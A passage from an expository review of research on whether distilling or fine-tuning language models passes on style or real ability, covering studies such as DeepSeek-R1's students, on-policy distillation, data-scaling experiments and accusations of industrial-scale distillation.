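Here *T* is the task, *δ* is the target score, *θ* is the model's weights, *P* is a program, and *P*<sub>θ</sub> is the same program with access to those weights. If a task needs a long program without the model but only a short one with it, the model already contained most of the necessary information. The hypothesis is then that this is true of many useful tasks.

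No procedure can find the shortest program with certainty, so the team built programs in three ways and measured their lengths. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples, and some contained a small set of adjustments to the weights. The team used the model itself to compress the text in the first two kinds. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes up about −log₂ *p* bits, so text that the model already rates as likely takes up almost no space. With the invented probabilities used earlier for "The capital is Dodoma.", the whole sentence takes about 6 bits, and "Dodoma" accounts for 4.3 of them.

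On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as 545 characters of plain text, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. In a control with random weights instead of pretrained ones, the best score any program could get from the smaller Olmo3-7B was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% with pretrained weights.

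This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it depends on what counts as a short program, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold. Some scores required large programs. The 3B model SmolLM3, for example, achieved its best arithmetic result only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. The measure also excludes the effort of finding a program, so even one of a few hundred bytes might take a great deal of data and computing to discover.

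A model can need even less information if it learns by trial and reward. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised a 7B model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by adjusting 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions reached only 83%, and imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward separates what matters from what doesn't, whereas a student that imitates text has to store incidental wording along with the useful steps. If they are right, training on a teacher's text is an inefficient way to bring out an ability, and it also passes on the teacher's style. The size of the gain is less certain, because the 7B model had already been trained as an assistant and scored 88.2% in a different test set-up before any of this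 training.

### Separating superficial changes from deeper ones

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, divide the effects of assistant training into those that a language model's final layer can learn alone, which they call superficial knowledge, and the rest. The final layer converts the output of the earlier layers into a probability for each token. They froze everything except this layer in the Llama 2 base models and trained it to match the chat versions' probabilities. It could learn to open an answer with "To find the total" instead of a heading, but it could not change how the earlier layers combined the numbers in a problem.

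They compared these models with the base models, the chat versions, and two cheaper methods: the URIAL prompt and fine-tuning on LIMA's examples.

| Model | Answers with the worst harm rating | GSM8K | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| with LIMA's examples | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| with the URIAL prompt | 7% | 4.9% | 41% |
| with a new final layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
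| chat version | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B base | 80% | 6.6% | 23% |
| with LIMA's examples | 82% | 11.4% | 51% |
| with the URIAL prompt | 5% | 17.7% | 50% |
| with a new final layer | 0% | 22.6% | 55% |
| chat version | 0% | 32.4% | 71% |

The new final layer was enough to eliminate the most harmful answers and, in a separate test, toxic language. It recovered about 58% of the chat versions' gain on arithmetic and about 78% on truthfulness. The arithmetic figure varies a lot between model families and works out to only about a quarter for Mistral-7B.

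A model judge rated Llama-2-7B with the URIAL prompt close to its chat version, but the table shows that the prompt recovered only about 6% of the gain in arithmetic.

In one of the test problems, a customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new final layer, it worked in steps and found the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but then added them up to $894. The chat version gave the correct total, $694. Most of the improvement with the new layer came from the step-by-step layout, so a change of format can improve competence as well as appearance, although it did not prevent the error in the last sum.

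It is debatable whether the remaining gap represents new ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to changes that fit in the final layer, and they found that retraining only that layer was a poor way to adapt Olmo3-7B to arithmetic. A base model could already have an ability but need changes in other layers to bring it out.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a case in which base models already had the information and assistant training connected it to their answers. He trained simple classifiers on models' internal states to detect whether a statement was true, including negated statements such as "Paris is not in France". The classifiers were nearly perfect for every model, before and after assistant training. Several base models still gave poor answers when asked directly, and assistant training corrected those answers, largely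 through changes in the middle layers. On another task, distinguishing human-written from AI-written German texts, assistant training made the answers worse on average.

### A harder case for the view

Students that copied a teacher's reasoning fit this view less well. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to make base models reason like their trained versions without changing any weights. The base model wrote the text, and the researchers nudged its internal state towards a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result, wherever the trained model would have chosen a different token. This recovered about 76% of the trained models' gain in mathematics when they had been trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when they were students of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

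Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while distillation installs new ones. They add that the guidance they gave the base model may be a poor match for distilled students. Their results for two models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, also allow another interpretation. With guidance from the model trained by reinforcement learning, the base model's score on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the distilled student's 97.6%. The base model therefore already had most of the ability this test requires, and the student may have learned a different route to the same answers. On harder problems the guided base model reached only 81.8%, against the student's 97.5%, so distillation may have added more new ability there.

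### When the base model lacks the teacher's knowledge

Fine-tuning cannot bring out a fact that the base model never learned. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's "accessible support" as the answers it can produce in practice within a limited number of attempts. Elicitation makes those answers more frequent, and creation adds new ones. They argue that imitation can do either, depending on whose answers the student copies.

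If this view is right, a student model with a more knowledgeable teacher should learn to answer every question as fully and confidently as the teacher, but its answers should be correct only where its own pretraining covers the subject. Asked about an obscure person, it would write a biography as long as the teacher's and fill the gaps with plausible made-up details.

Training a model on unfamiliar facts causes errors, including on questions it used to answer correctly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a base model repeatedly on each question and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on unknown facts alone. It answered 37.5% of a separate set of questions correctly when they stopped training early, but 25.8% when they continued until it had memorised the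 training facts. On questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Fine-tuning can add facts, so the strict form of the hypothesis goes too far. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5B model learned about 95% of 8,000 facts it hadn't known. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell by about 15 points, but a penalty for drifting from its earlier probabilities reduced the drop to about 2 points. "Almost entirely during pretraining" fairly describes where most models' knowledge comes from, but it isn't a limit on what fine-tuning can do.

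If the prediction is right, a student should make fewer errors when its training answers contain only facts it can already recall. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this with 3,468 human-written examples. They questioned the base model, Qwen3-4B, about each factual claim in the answers and removed the claims it could not consistently recall. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. The subject's Wikipedia page supported 36.0% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.2% after fine-tuning on the trimmed answers.

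Much of the improvement came from the second model declining to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 for the first. By Becker and colleagues' figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Trimming the answers gave the student no new knowledge, but it made the student less likely to write a full biography of someone it knew little about, a habit it would otherwise pick up from a better-informed teacher.

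## The view that distillation passes on real ability

Becker and colleagues made a student more reliable by removing whatever it didn't already know from its training examples. Supporters of the third view think this gives up too early on teaching the student new material, because a good teacher can give a student abilities that its base model lacked. They attribute the disappointing results of the 2023 students to weak base models and poor training data. The Berkeley team's collection of posted conversations, for instance, contained few examples of solving hard problems.

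Researchers at Microsoft made this case within weeks of the Berkeley preprint. They trained Orca, a LLaMA student, on step-by-step explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4 as well as their answers. Much stronger evidence came in January 2025, from students of a model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had trained to reason at length.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The teacher, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), has 671 billion weights and owes much of its skill to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Before it answers, it writes a long reasoning trace in which it may check a result or try another approach. To create training examples, DeepSeek had a late version of the model attempt each problem several times. DeepSeek kept only correct attempts and discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 examples, and the company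 added 200,000 more on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing models to imitate the 800,000 examples, without using the teacher's probabilities or reinforcement learning. The results below show the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over many attempts. AIME is an American mathematics contest, and MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

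| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student from Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student from Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student from Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student from Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student from Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
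| Student from Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a confident style can't raise a model's score. The 7B student, which is no bigger than the smaller LLaMA in the Berkeley study, solved six times as many of these problems as GPT-4o. It also beat the 39.2% scored by DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter assistant built from the same base model as the teacher.

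The gains were uneven. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the 7B student on the science questions, although DeepSeek states that the student outperformed it "across the board". The 1.5B student beat GPT-4o comfortably in mathematics but trailed it badly in programming and in science, where it scored only about nine points above guessing. One likely reason for the weak science results is that science questions depend more on facts, which a small model has less room to store. The two smallest Qwen students also started from base models specialised in mathematics, so better pretraining contributed to their results along with distillation.

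DeepSeek's first paper gives no scores for the six models before this training, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. Venhoff and colleagues' arithmetic results for the 32B Qwen model provide part of the missing comparison. The later journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the students also surpassed the assistants that the original developers had made from the same models.

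### Copying a reasoner or learning by trial

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the 32B Qwen base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. This model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the student that had imitated R1. The student also scored higher on the other three tests, though by less than three points on MATH-500.

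The comparison is good evidence for the third view because both models started from the same base. If imitation only made the base model's existing abilities easier to use, reinforcement learning might have done so just as well. The reinforcement-learning model still scored lower than the distilled model when DeepSeek let it answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score to 60.0%. That is not conclusive, since a model may find the right answer in a few attempts but give a wrong answer more often. More training might also have improved the reinforcement-learning model.

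The result does not show that imitation can replace reinforcement learning, because the student learned from a far larger model that had already gone through it. Someone still had to pay for that model's training. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical but that advancing beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Supporters of the second view can point to another of DeepSeek's results. Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning the company's large base model on only a few thousand worked examples, which produced an early version of R1, raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. A few thousand examples can hardly have taught the model that much mathematics, so it probably already had most of the necessary knowledge. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex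 reasoning tasks". Their small students are better evidence of new ability, because a small base model has less existing ability to bring out, although whether such students copy the form of reasoning or its function is a separate dispute.

### On-policy distillation

R1's students learned entirely from text they had not generated themselves, which is a weakness when solutions are long. If a student has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in a 100-step solution. The teacher's selected solutions rarely contain the same mistakes, so the student gets little practice in noticing and correcting them.

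In on-policy distillation, the teacher instead scores the student's own attempts. At every position, the training program compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference. The updated student then attempts new problems, so each round of training addresses its current mistakes.

The loss in the version set out by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, is the average of this quantity over problems and the student's solutions to them:

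$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a \in V} p_{\text{student}}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(a)}{q_{\text{teacher}}(a)}$$

Here *T* is the length of the student's solution and *V* is the vocabulary. Both probabilities depend on everything the student has written before position *t*.

In an invented example, a student model has reached "17 × 6 =" in the middle of a problem. It gives "112" a probability of 0.60, the correct "102" 0.30, and everything else 0.10. The teacher's probabilities for the same three are 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. The difference at this position is about 1.85. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04, the difference falls to about 0.04. Thinking Machines' version scores only the token that the student wrote, so if that was "112", it would discourage "112" without indicating a replacement. Comparing the whole vocabulary also raises the probability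 of "102".

If the student writes "112" anyway, training also covers the next few tokens. A good teacher may put most of its probability on a word such as "wait", or on redoing the multiplication, and the student learns to do the same after its own errors. As in Thinking Machines' version, though, a token that the student almost never writes is barely reinforced, even if the teacher gives it a high probability.

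Wang, Li and colleagues tested the method on three small students, using an 8B Qwen model as the teacher and about 17,000 mathematics problems for training. The figures are average scores on ten mathematics tests. The last column shows results for their own method, which combines the teacher's probabilities with a reward for correct answers.

| Student | Before | On-policy distillation | Combined method |
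|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9 | 44.8 | 46.5 |
| R1's 1.5B student | 31.7 | 35.3 | 40.0 |

A gain of nearly ten points for the 4B student is large, given that the teacher was only twice its size. The method also needs fewer attempts per problem than the study's reinforcement learning, which has the student write eight solutions and compares them. On-policy distillation worked about as well with one solution per problem as with eight.

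But with plain on-policy distillation, the students improved quickly, then levelled off or got worse, especially when teacher and student came from different model families. Wang, Li and colleagues think this happens because the loss rewards agreement with the teacher everywhere, even in unsuccessful solutions. Their combined method uses the teacher's preferences only to decide which tokens deserve credit in successful solutions, and relies on the reward alone for unsuccessful ones. The improvement over plain on-policy distillation was largest for R1's student, which came from a different family than the teacher.

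### Distillation during pretraining

All of these students had finished pretraining before they met their teacher, so a supporter of the second view can always suggest that the ability was there already. That reply is much weaker when the teacher takes part in pretraining itself. In May 2026, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained students from scratch on a mixture of two losses:

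$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

The first is the ordinary pretraining loss on the actual next token, and the second penalises differences from the teacher's probabilities. When *α* is 0, there is no distillation. Lu and Liu paired a student of 1.7 billion weights with 24 teachers, which had 0.7 to 8 billion weights and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. The student always trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web text.

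They measured the results mainly by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. The sentence about Dodoma, with a loss of 0.82, has a perplexity of about 2.3. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

One teacher matched the student in size and amount of training, and differed only in its random starting point and the order of its data. Distilling from it still lowered the student's perplexity by 1.0% on new text of the kind used in training, and by an average of 3.5% on 11 other collections, including program code, court judgments and medical questions. With 23 of the 24 teachers, the student did better relative to ordinary pretraining on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. With an 8B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens, perplexity fell by 8.9% on unfamiliar text and 4.2% on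 familiar text.

A student seems to learn something more general than style from its teacher's probabilities, perhaps because information about plausible alternative words is also useful in text unlike its training data. If the student learned only style, distillation should help it most on text that resembles that data.

The effects on tasks were small. The equal teacher raised the student's average accuracy on 15 tests from 40.1% by about 0.6 percentage points, a relative gain of 1.5%. Lu and Liu also tried six values of *α* for each pairing and reported the best one for each kind of measurement. This makes distillation look slightly better than it is, though they found the same patterns with a single value for all three kinds. Their method requires the teacher's probabilities, so their results don't show what a student can learn from text.

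### What a successful student needs

The first requirement is data that covers the target task. Narrow imitation improved the Berkeley team's students on Natural Questions because the training data covered that task, and three-quarters of the examples for R1's students were worked problems like those they were later tested on. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, July 2026), a small study, illustrates how unevenly ability can pass to a student even when the data covers the task exactly.

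Chaganti, an independent researcher, wanted a model small enough for a laptop that could summarise a news article and attach five labels, such as its tone and urgency. The student was Qwen3-0.6B, and the two teachers were 8B Llama models, one distilled from R1 and the other an ordinary assistant. Each teacher produced answers for 401 articles, and the student trained on the final answers without the reasoning behind them. Three model judges then applied eight yes-or-no checks to the student's summaries of 93 new articles.

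The reasoning teacher's student closed 58% of the gap between the untrained model and the teacher, and took 0.8 seconds per article, compared with the teacher's 39. The other teacher's student did no better on summaries than the untrained model. Since the two teachers were the same size, Chaganti attributes the gain to the first teacher's training in reasoning.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. The student scored 16.8 points higher than the untrained model when software forced the untrained model to use the correct output format. When the untrained model's prompt instead included two or three examples, the lead shrank to 4.9 points. Most of the improvement was therefore available without distillation, as the second view predicts.

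The eight checks also covered very different qualities. The student closed 92% of the gap to its teacher on length, but only 12% on faithfulness to the article. It was especially prone to invent details when the article was short. On the 22 shortest articles, the judges found 55% of its summaries faithful, compared with 74% for students of the ordinary assistant. With so few articles, that difference isn't statistically significant, and no human checked the judges' decisions. Still, a student that matches its teacher's length much better than its accuracy looks a lot like the ones in the Berkeley study.

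The student must also be able to follow the teacher. In Lu and Liu's experiment, students learned more from better teachers only up to a point. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion weights, the same size as the student, improved the student's accuracy on the 15 tests by 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for the 3.8B teacher and 2.8% for the 8B teacher. These differences are small and the tests are noisy, but the results are consistent with the problems on-policy distillation had across model families.

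### When better answers make worse lessons

Even a correct and well-explained answer may be a poor training example for a student model if its style is unfamiliar. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, eight attempts at each of 100,000 mathematics problems and kept the roughly 34,000 that it solved at least once. They prepared four sets of solutions to these problems, scored each set with a reward model (a model trained to grade answers), and fine-tuned a copy of the student on each set.

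| Source of the solutions | Reward model's score | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, weighted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from scratch | 1.88 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| The original dataset | 1.78 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| The student's own, revised by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| The student's own | 1.47 | 22.7 | 37.1 |

Under weighted fine-tuning, the order was exactly reversed. The student's own solutions, which the reward model scored lowest, produced the best student, and GPT-5.2's produced the worst. Qian and colleagues found the same advantage for a student's own solutions with a 7B Qwen model and with models from two other families.

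*The Quality-Utility Paradox* traces the problem partly to notation. The student tended to put spaces around mathematical symbols and words between equations. GPT-5.2 wrote the same steps in denser expressions, even when told to change as little as possible. A human reader would barely notice the difference, but the student has to learn to predict the unfamiliar tokens, which does not improve its mathematics. The researchers then had another model correct the reasoning while keeping the student's way of writing. According to the paper's conference abstract, students trained on these solutions matched or surpassed those trained on their own solutions. This supports the explanation, although the second reviser was a larger Qwen model whose habits were probably already closer to the student's.

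The experiment's weighted fine-tuning favours the student's own solutions, because it multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the student already gives it. "Dodoma", with a probability of 0.05, would count only a twentieth as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. The method therefore reduces the influence of tokens to which the student gives a low probability, and a teacher's text contains more of these than the student's own. With ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-5.2's solutions did slightly better than the student's, so the abstract's claim that they "consistently" underperform is too strong.

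The other is the choice of problems. The researchers kept only those that the student could already solve, which left out the ones where a stronger teacher had most to offer. R1's smallest student began from the same Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model and reached 83.9% on MATH-500 and 28.9% on AIME, while the best student in Qian and colleagues' comparison reached 70.0% and 10.0%. DeepSeek used over twenty times as many examples and allowed much longer answers, so the two results are not directly comparable. But they rule out the idea that a small model learns best from itself. Enough good examples can outweigh the harm done by an unfamiliar style.

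### What developers think they can copy

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Their advisory on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and states that DeepSeek used it to train R1 itself. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. That is nearly 3,000 times the number of examples used to train Alpaca. Anthropic adds that fewer exchanges produced significant gains in its own research, including on tasks that the exchanges barely covered. If these accounts are right, several leading developers believe that a teacher's outputs pass on far more than style. When the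 White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

A company's willingness to collect so much data is only indirect evidence that the data works. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, and its account includes no scores for its own experiments. Others doubt that text alone can pass on so much ability. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a company whose lead comes from its base model has little to fear from imitators, and Lambert describes teacher text as mainly a way to get reasoning started before reinforcement learning takes over. Some of what Anthropic reports fits Lambert's description. It says that Alibaba used Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning, and that another company, Zhipu, used it to grade answers, filter training data and write tasks with tests. Part of whatever those companies' models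 gained from Claude would therefore have come from judgements and practice problems rather than copied answers.

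## Why style is learned sooner than knowledge

Style and ability respond differently to the amount of training data, so a student trained on 52,000 answers, like Alpaca, may learn different things from the same teacher than one trained on millions. If a hundred examples are enough to teach a format but reasoning keeps improving over thousands, a student trained on a small set of copied answers will sound like its teacher but solve few of the same problems. The superficial alignment hypothesis seems to predict that the extra thousands of examples add little, since the student has only a format to learn.

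### Format after a hundred examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this prediction on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3 (8B and 70B), Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and Mistral (7B) base models. They trained separate copies of the smaller models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier where a dataset ran out, and did fewer runs with the 70B models.

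The four tasks were school arithmetic (GSM8K, with 7,500 training examples), programming (10,000), following detailed instructions (5,000 or 15,000, from two datasets) and multi-hop questions (2,700), which take two steps to answer. For example, to answer "What government position did the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold?", a model must first work out that she was Shirley Temple. The examples came from existing datasets rather than one chosen teacher, but the training calculation is the same as in imitation.

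Scores kept rising with more data, roughly along this curve:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here *P* is the score in per cent, *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model and task. For Llama-3 8B in arithmetic, *a* was 19.47 and *b* was 7.66, which gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by 2 to the power 1/*b*, or about 1.09 here. The same model's score rose by only 3% per doubling in programming, while Mistral's rose by 15% in arithmetic.

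The scores clearly keep rising, but the evidence for this exact curve is weak. Each fit uses only a few data points, and the arithmetic curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, so the actual scores must level off at some point. To check that the model had not simply seen the test problems in pretraining, Raghavendra and colleagues also tested it on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, and found much the same trend.

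To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o check wrong answers from Llama-3 8B and 70B separately for format errors and reasoning errors, and also for calculation errors in arithmetic. After 100 examples, format errors had almost disappeared. Reasoning errors fell further with 1,000 examples and again with the full dataset. In arithmetic, total errors tracked reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) more closely than format errors (0.93), but that difference means little with only four levels of training to compare. The error counts are better evidence.

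This is a good case against the claim that a few examples exhaust what fine-tuning can do, but it does not settle whether the later gains reflect new ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who reply to this study, found that a pretrained model may need a very long program to reach its best score, while a model with assistant training needs a far shorter one. A slow rise in scores could therefore mean that an ability is already present but takes a lot of data to bring out. Raghavendra and colleagues partly concede this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

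### A judge that preferred the wrong answers

In the same study, Raghavendra and colleagues compared style and competence directly. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general chat examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task. They measured accuracy, then asked GPT-4o which of two answers was better, using the LIMA team's judging instructions.

| | Arithmetic | Multi-hop questions |
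|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, chat examples | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy, task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| Judge preferred the chat model | 84.4% | 20% |
| Judge preferred the task model | 0.24% | 57% |
| Judge preferred neither | 14.2% | 23% |

In arithmetic, the task model solved three times as many problems as the chat model, but GPT-4o preferred its answer on only 0.24% of the test, or about three of 1,319 problems. The task model's lead of 31.8 points means that it was right and the chat model was wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. Even if every verdict of "neither" fell within that 31.8%, GPT-4o must have chosen a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of the test. That figure would be lower if the scoring software missed correct answers in the chat model's looser prose.

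On the multi-hop test, by contrast, the judge's preference matched the accuracy scores. The study does not explain the difference, but it may come from how the answers look. The arithmetic examples use a clipped notation, with sub-questions, asterisks and a row of hash signs before the final number. The multi-hop examples begin "Let's answer this step-by-step" and end by stating the answer in a sentence, so a model trained on them loses much less in presentation. The multi-hop test also had only 100 questions. On this evidence, a judge's preference can be badly wrong about competence on some tasks, though not on all.

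### Teaching only the layout

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, separated layout from content much more sharply. They fine-tuned the OLMo-2 1B base model on as few as eight examples, each with a simple addition question, one line of working and a final answer. In one version every sum was false, such as 655 + 115 = 26. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real GSM8K problems and counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

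| Training before reinforcement learning | Problems solved afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| GSM8K's correct worked solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight true sums | 60.9% |
| Eight false sums | 69.3% |

Eight false sums cannot have taught the model arithmetic, so they must have helped by showing it how to set out an answer. Without them, the model's working was poorly formatted and reinforcement learning achieved much less. The ranking of the last three rows is less reliable, because false sums have no obvious advantage over true ones, and a gap of more than eight points between them suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run. The study also covers only one small model and one test.

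Reasoning does not always lag so far behind style. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* describes 32B models that scored 89% on MATH-500 after fine-tuning on fairly small sets of long worked solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81.4%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) discusses a similar result from 1,000 examples and concludes that the reasoning was already in the pretrained weights. If so, the delay depends on the base model, and a student that can already nearly do a task may learn to do it almost as quickly as it learns the teacher's style.

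### How repetition favours style

The imitation loss may explain why models usually learn style before knowledge. "Dodoma" accounts for most of the loss in its own sentence, but across a whole dataset the teacher may name Dodoma once and use the same layout thousands of times, so the layout can contribute more to the total loss.

In an invented example, a student trains on 10,000 of the teacher's answers, each 200 tokens long. In every answer, 20 tokens are part of the teacher's style, such as list numbers, stock openings and a closing "Overall". Another 10 state facts the student doesn't know, and no fact appears twice. Training raises the student's probability for each style token from 0.10 to 0.80, and for each factual token from 0.05 to 0.99.

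| | House style | "Dodoma" | All unfamiliar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the dataset | 200,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Loss saved per token | 2.08 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Fall in the average loss | 0.208 | 0.0000015 | 0.149 |

Learning about Dodoma lowers the loss more per token than learning the style does, but it barely changes the average. All the facts together lower the average loss nearly three-quarters as much as the style does. Style is learned sooner because it carries over from one answer to another. The 2,000 style tokens in the first 100 answers all teach the same few habits, which also lower the loss on the other 9,900 answers. The 1,000 facts in those 100 answers don't help with any other answer.

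Reasoning falls between style and knowledge. In one GSM8K training problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The row of hash signs before the answer appears in every solution in the set, while the total of 72 is specific to this problem. Halving a number when a problem contains "half as many" helps with some of the other problems, provided the student recognises when it applies.

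*Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) gives a procedure for making this distinction. The researchers shuffle a dataset so that questions no longer match their answers, fine-tune a model on the result, and compare its loss on each token with the original model's. They class a token as boilerplate if its loss has fallen, because the model could learn to predict it without the right question, and as reasoning otherwise. If Natalia's question were paired with the solution to a different problem, a model could still learn to predict the hash signs, but not the 72. The procedure shows that a model can learn boilerplate separately from content, but it does not measure which a student learns first in ordinary training.

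### What repetition does not explain

Several experiments show that models learn style early. Raghavendra and colleagues found that format errors vanished after 100 examples, and the Berkeley student model had ChatGPT's authoritative tone at the smallest amount of data reported. The idea that models learn style sooner because it is repeated more often is still a conjecture, because none of these studies varied how often a stylistic feature or a fact appeared while holding everything else fixed.

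How quickly a model learns an answer depends on what it already associates with the question, as well as on how often the answer appears. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on 6,142 short factual questions. In one set, half the facts were known to the model beforehand and half were unknown. Every question had the same format and each fact came up equally often, but the model learned to reproduce the known answers much sooner. When its accuracy on separate questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it had fitted most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Numbered lists and confident explanations are common in pretraining text, so a student may learn its teacher's style quickly partly because little of that style is new to it.

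Kaplan and colleagues found the same order in a newer model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which mastered the question-and-answer format in the first one or two passes through its training set and learned unknown facts afterwards. They also separated the two kinds of learning by training only some of the model's layers. A language model alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store many facts. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model gave 94.6% of the known answers in its training set, so it had learned the task, but only 1.0% of the unknown ones. When they trained every layer, it learned nearly all of the unknown answers too.

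Slow learning still leaves room for new facts, though using them is harder. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's pretraining, some direct and some multi-hop. They compared the base model with a copy already trained on older multi-hop questions:

| Multi-hop questions about the news answered correctly | Base model | Copy trained on older multi-hop questions |
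|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the events | 12% | 27% |
| After fine-tuning on the events | 37% | 55% |
| With the relevant event in the prompt | 34% | 71% |

They conclude that practice in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. The fine-tuning results give little support for that, since the two models gained similar amounts (25 and 28 points) and most of the practised copy's lead existed before it learned about any of the events. The last row is much better evidence that practice helps a model use a fact given in its prompt. Other attempts to teach models new facts by fine-tuning have gone worse. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored as high as 80% on questions similar to its training data but recalled nothing about new entities with uncommon names.

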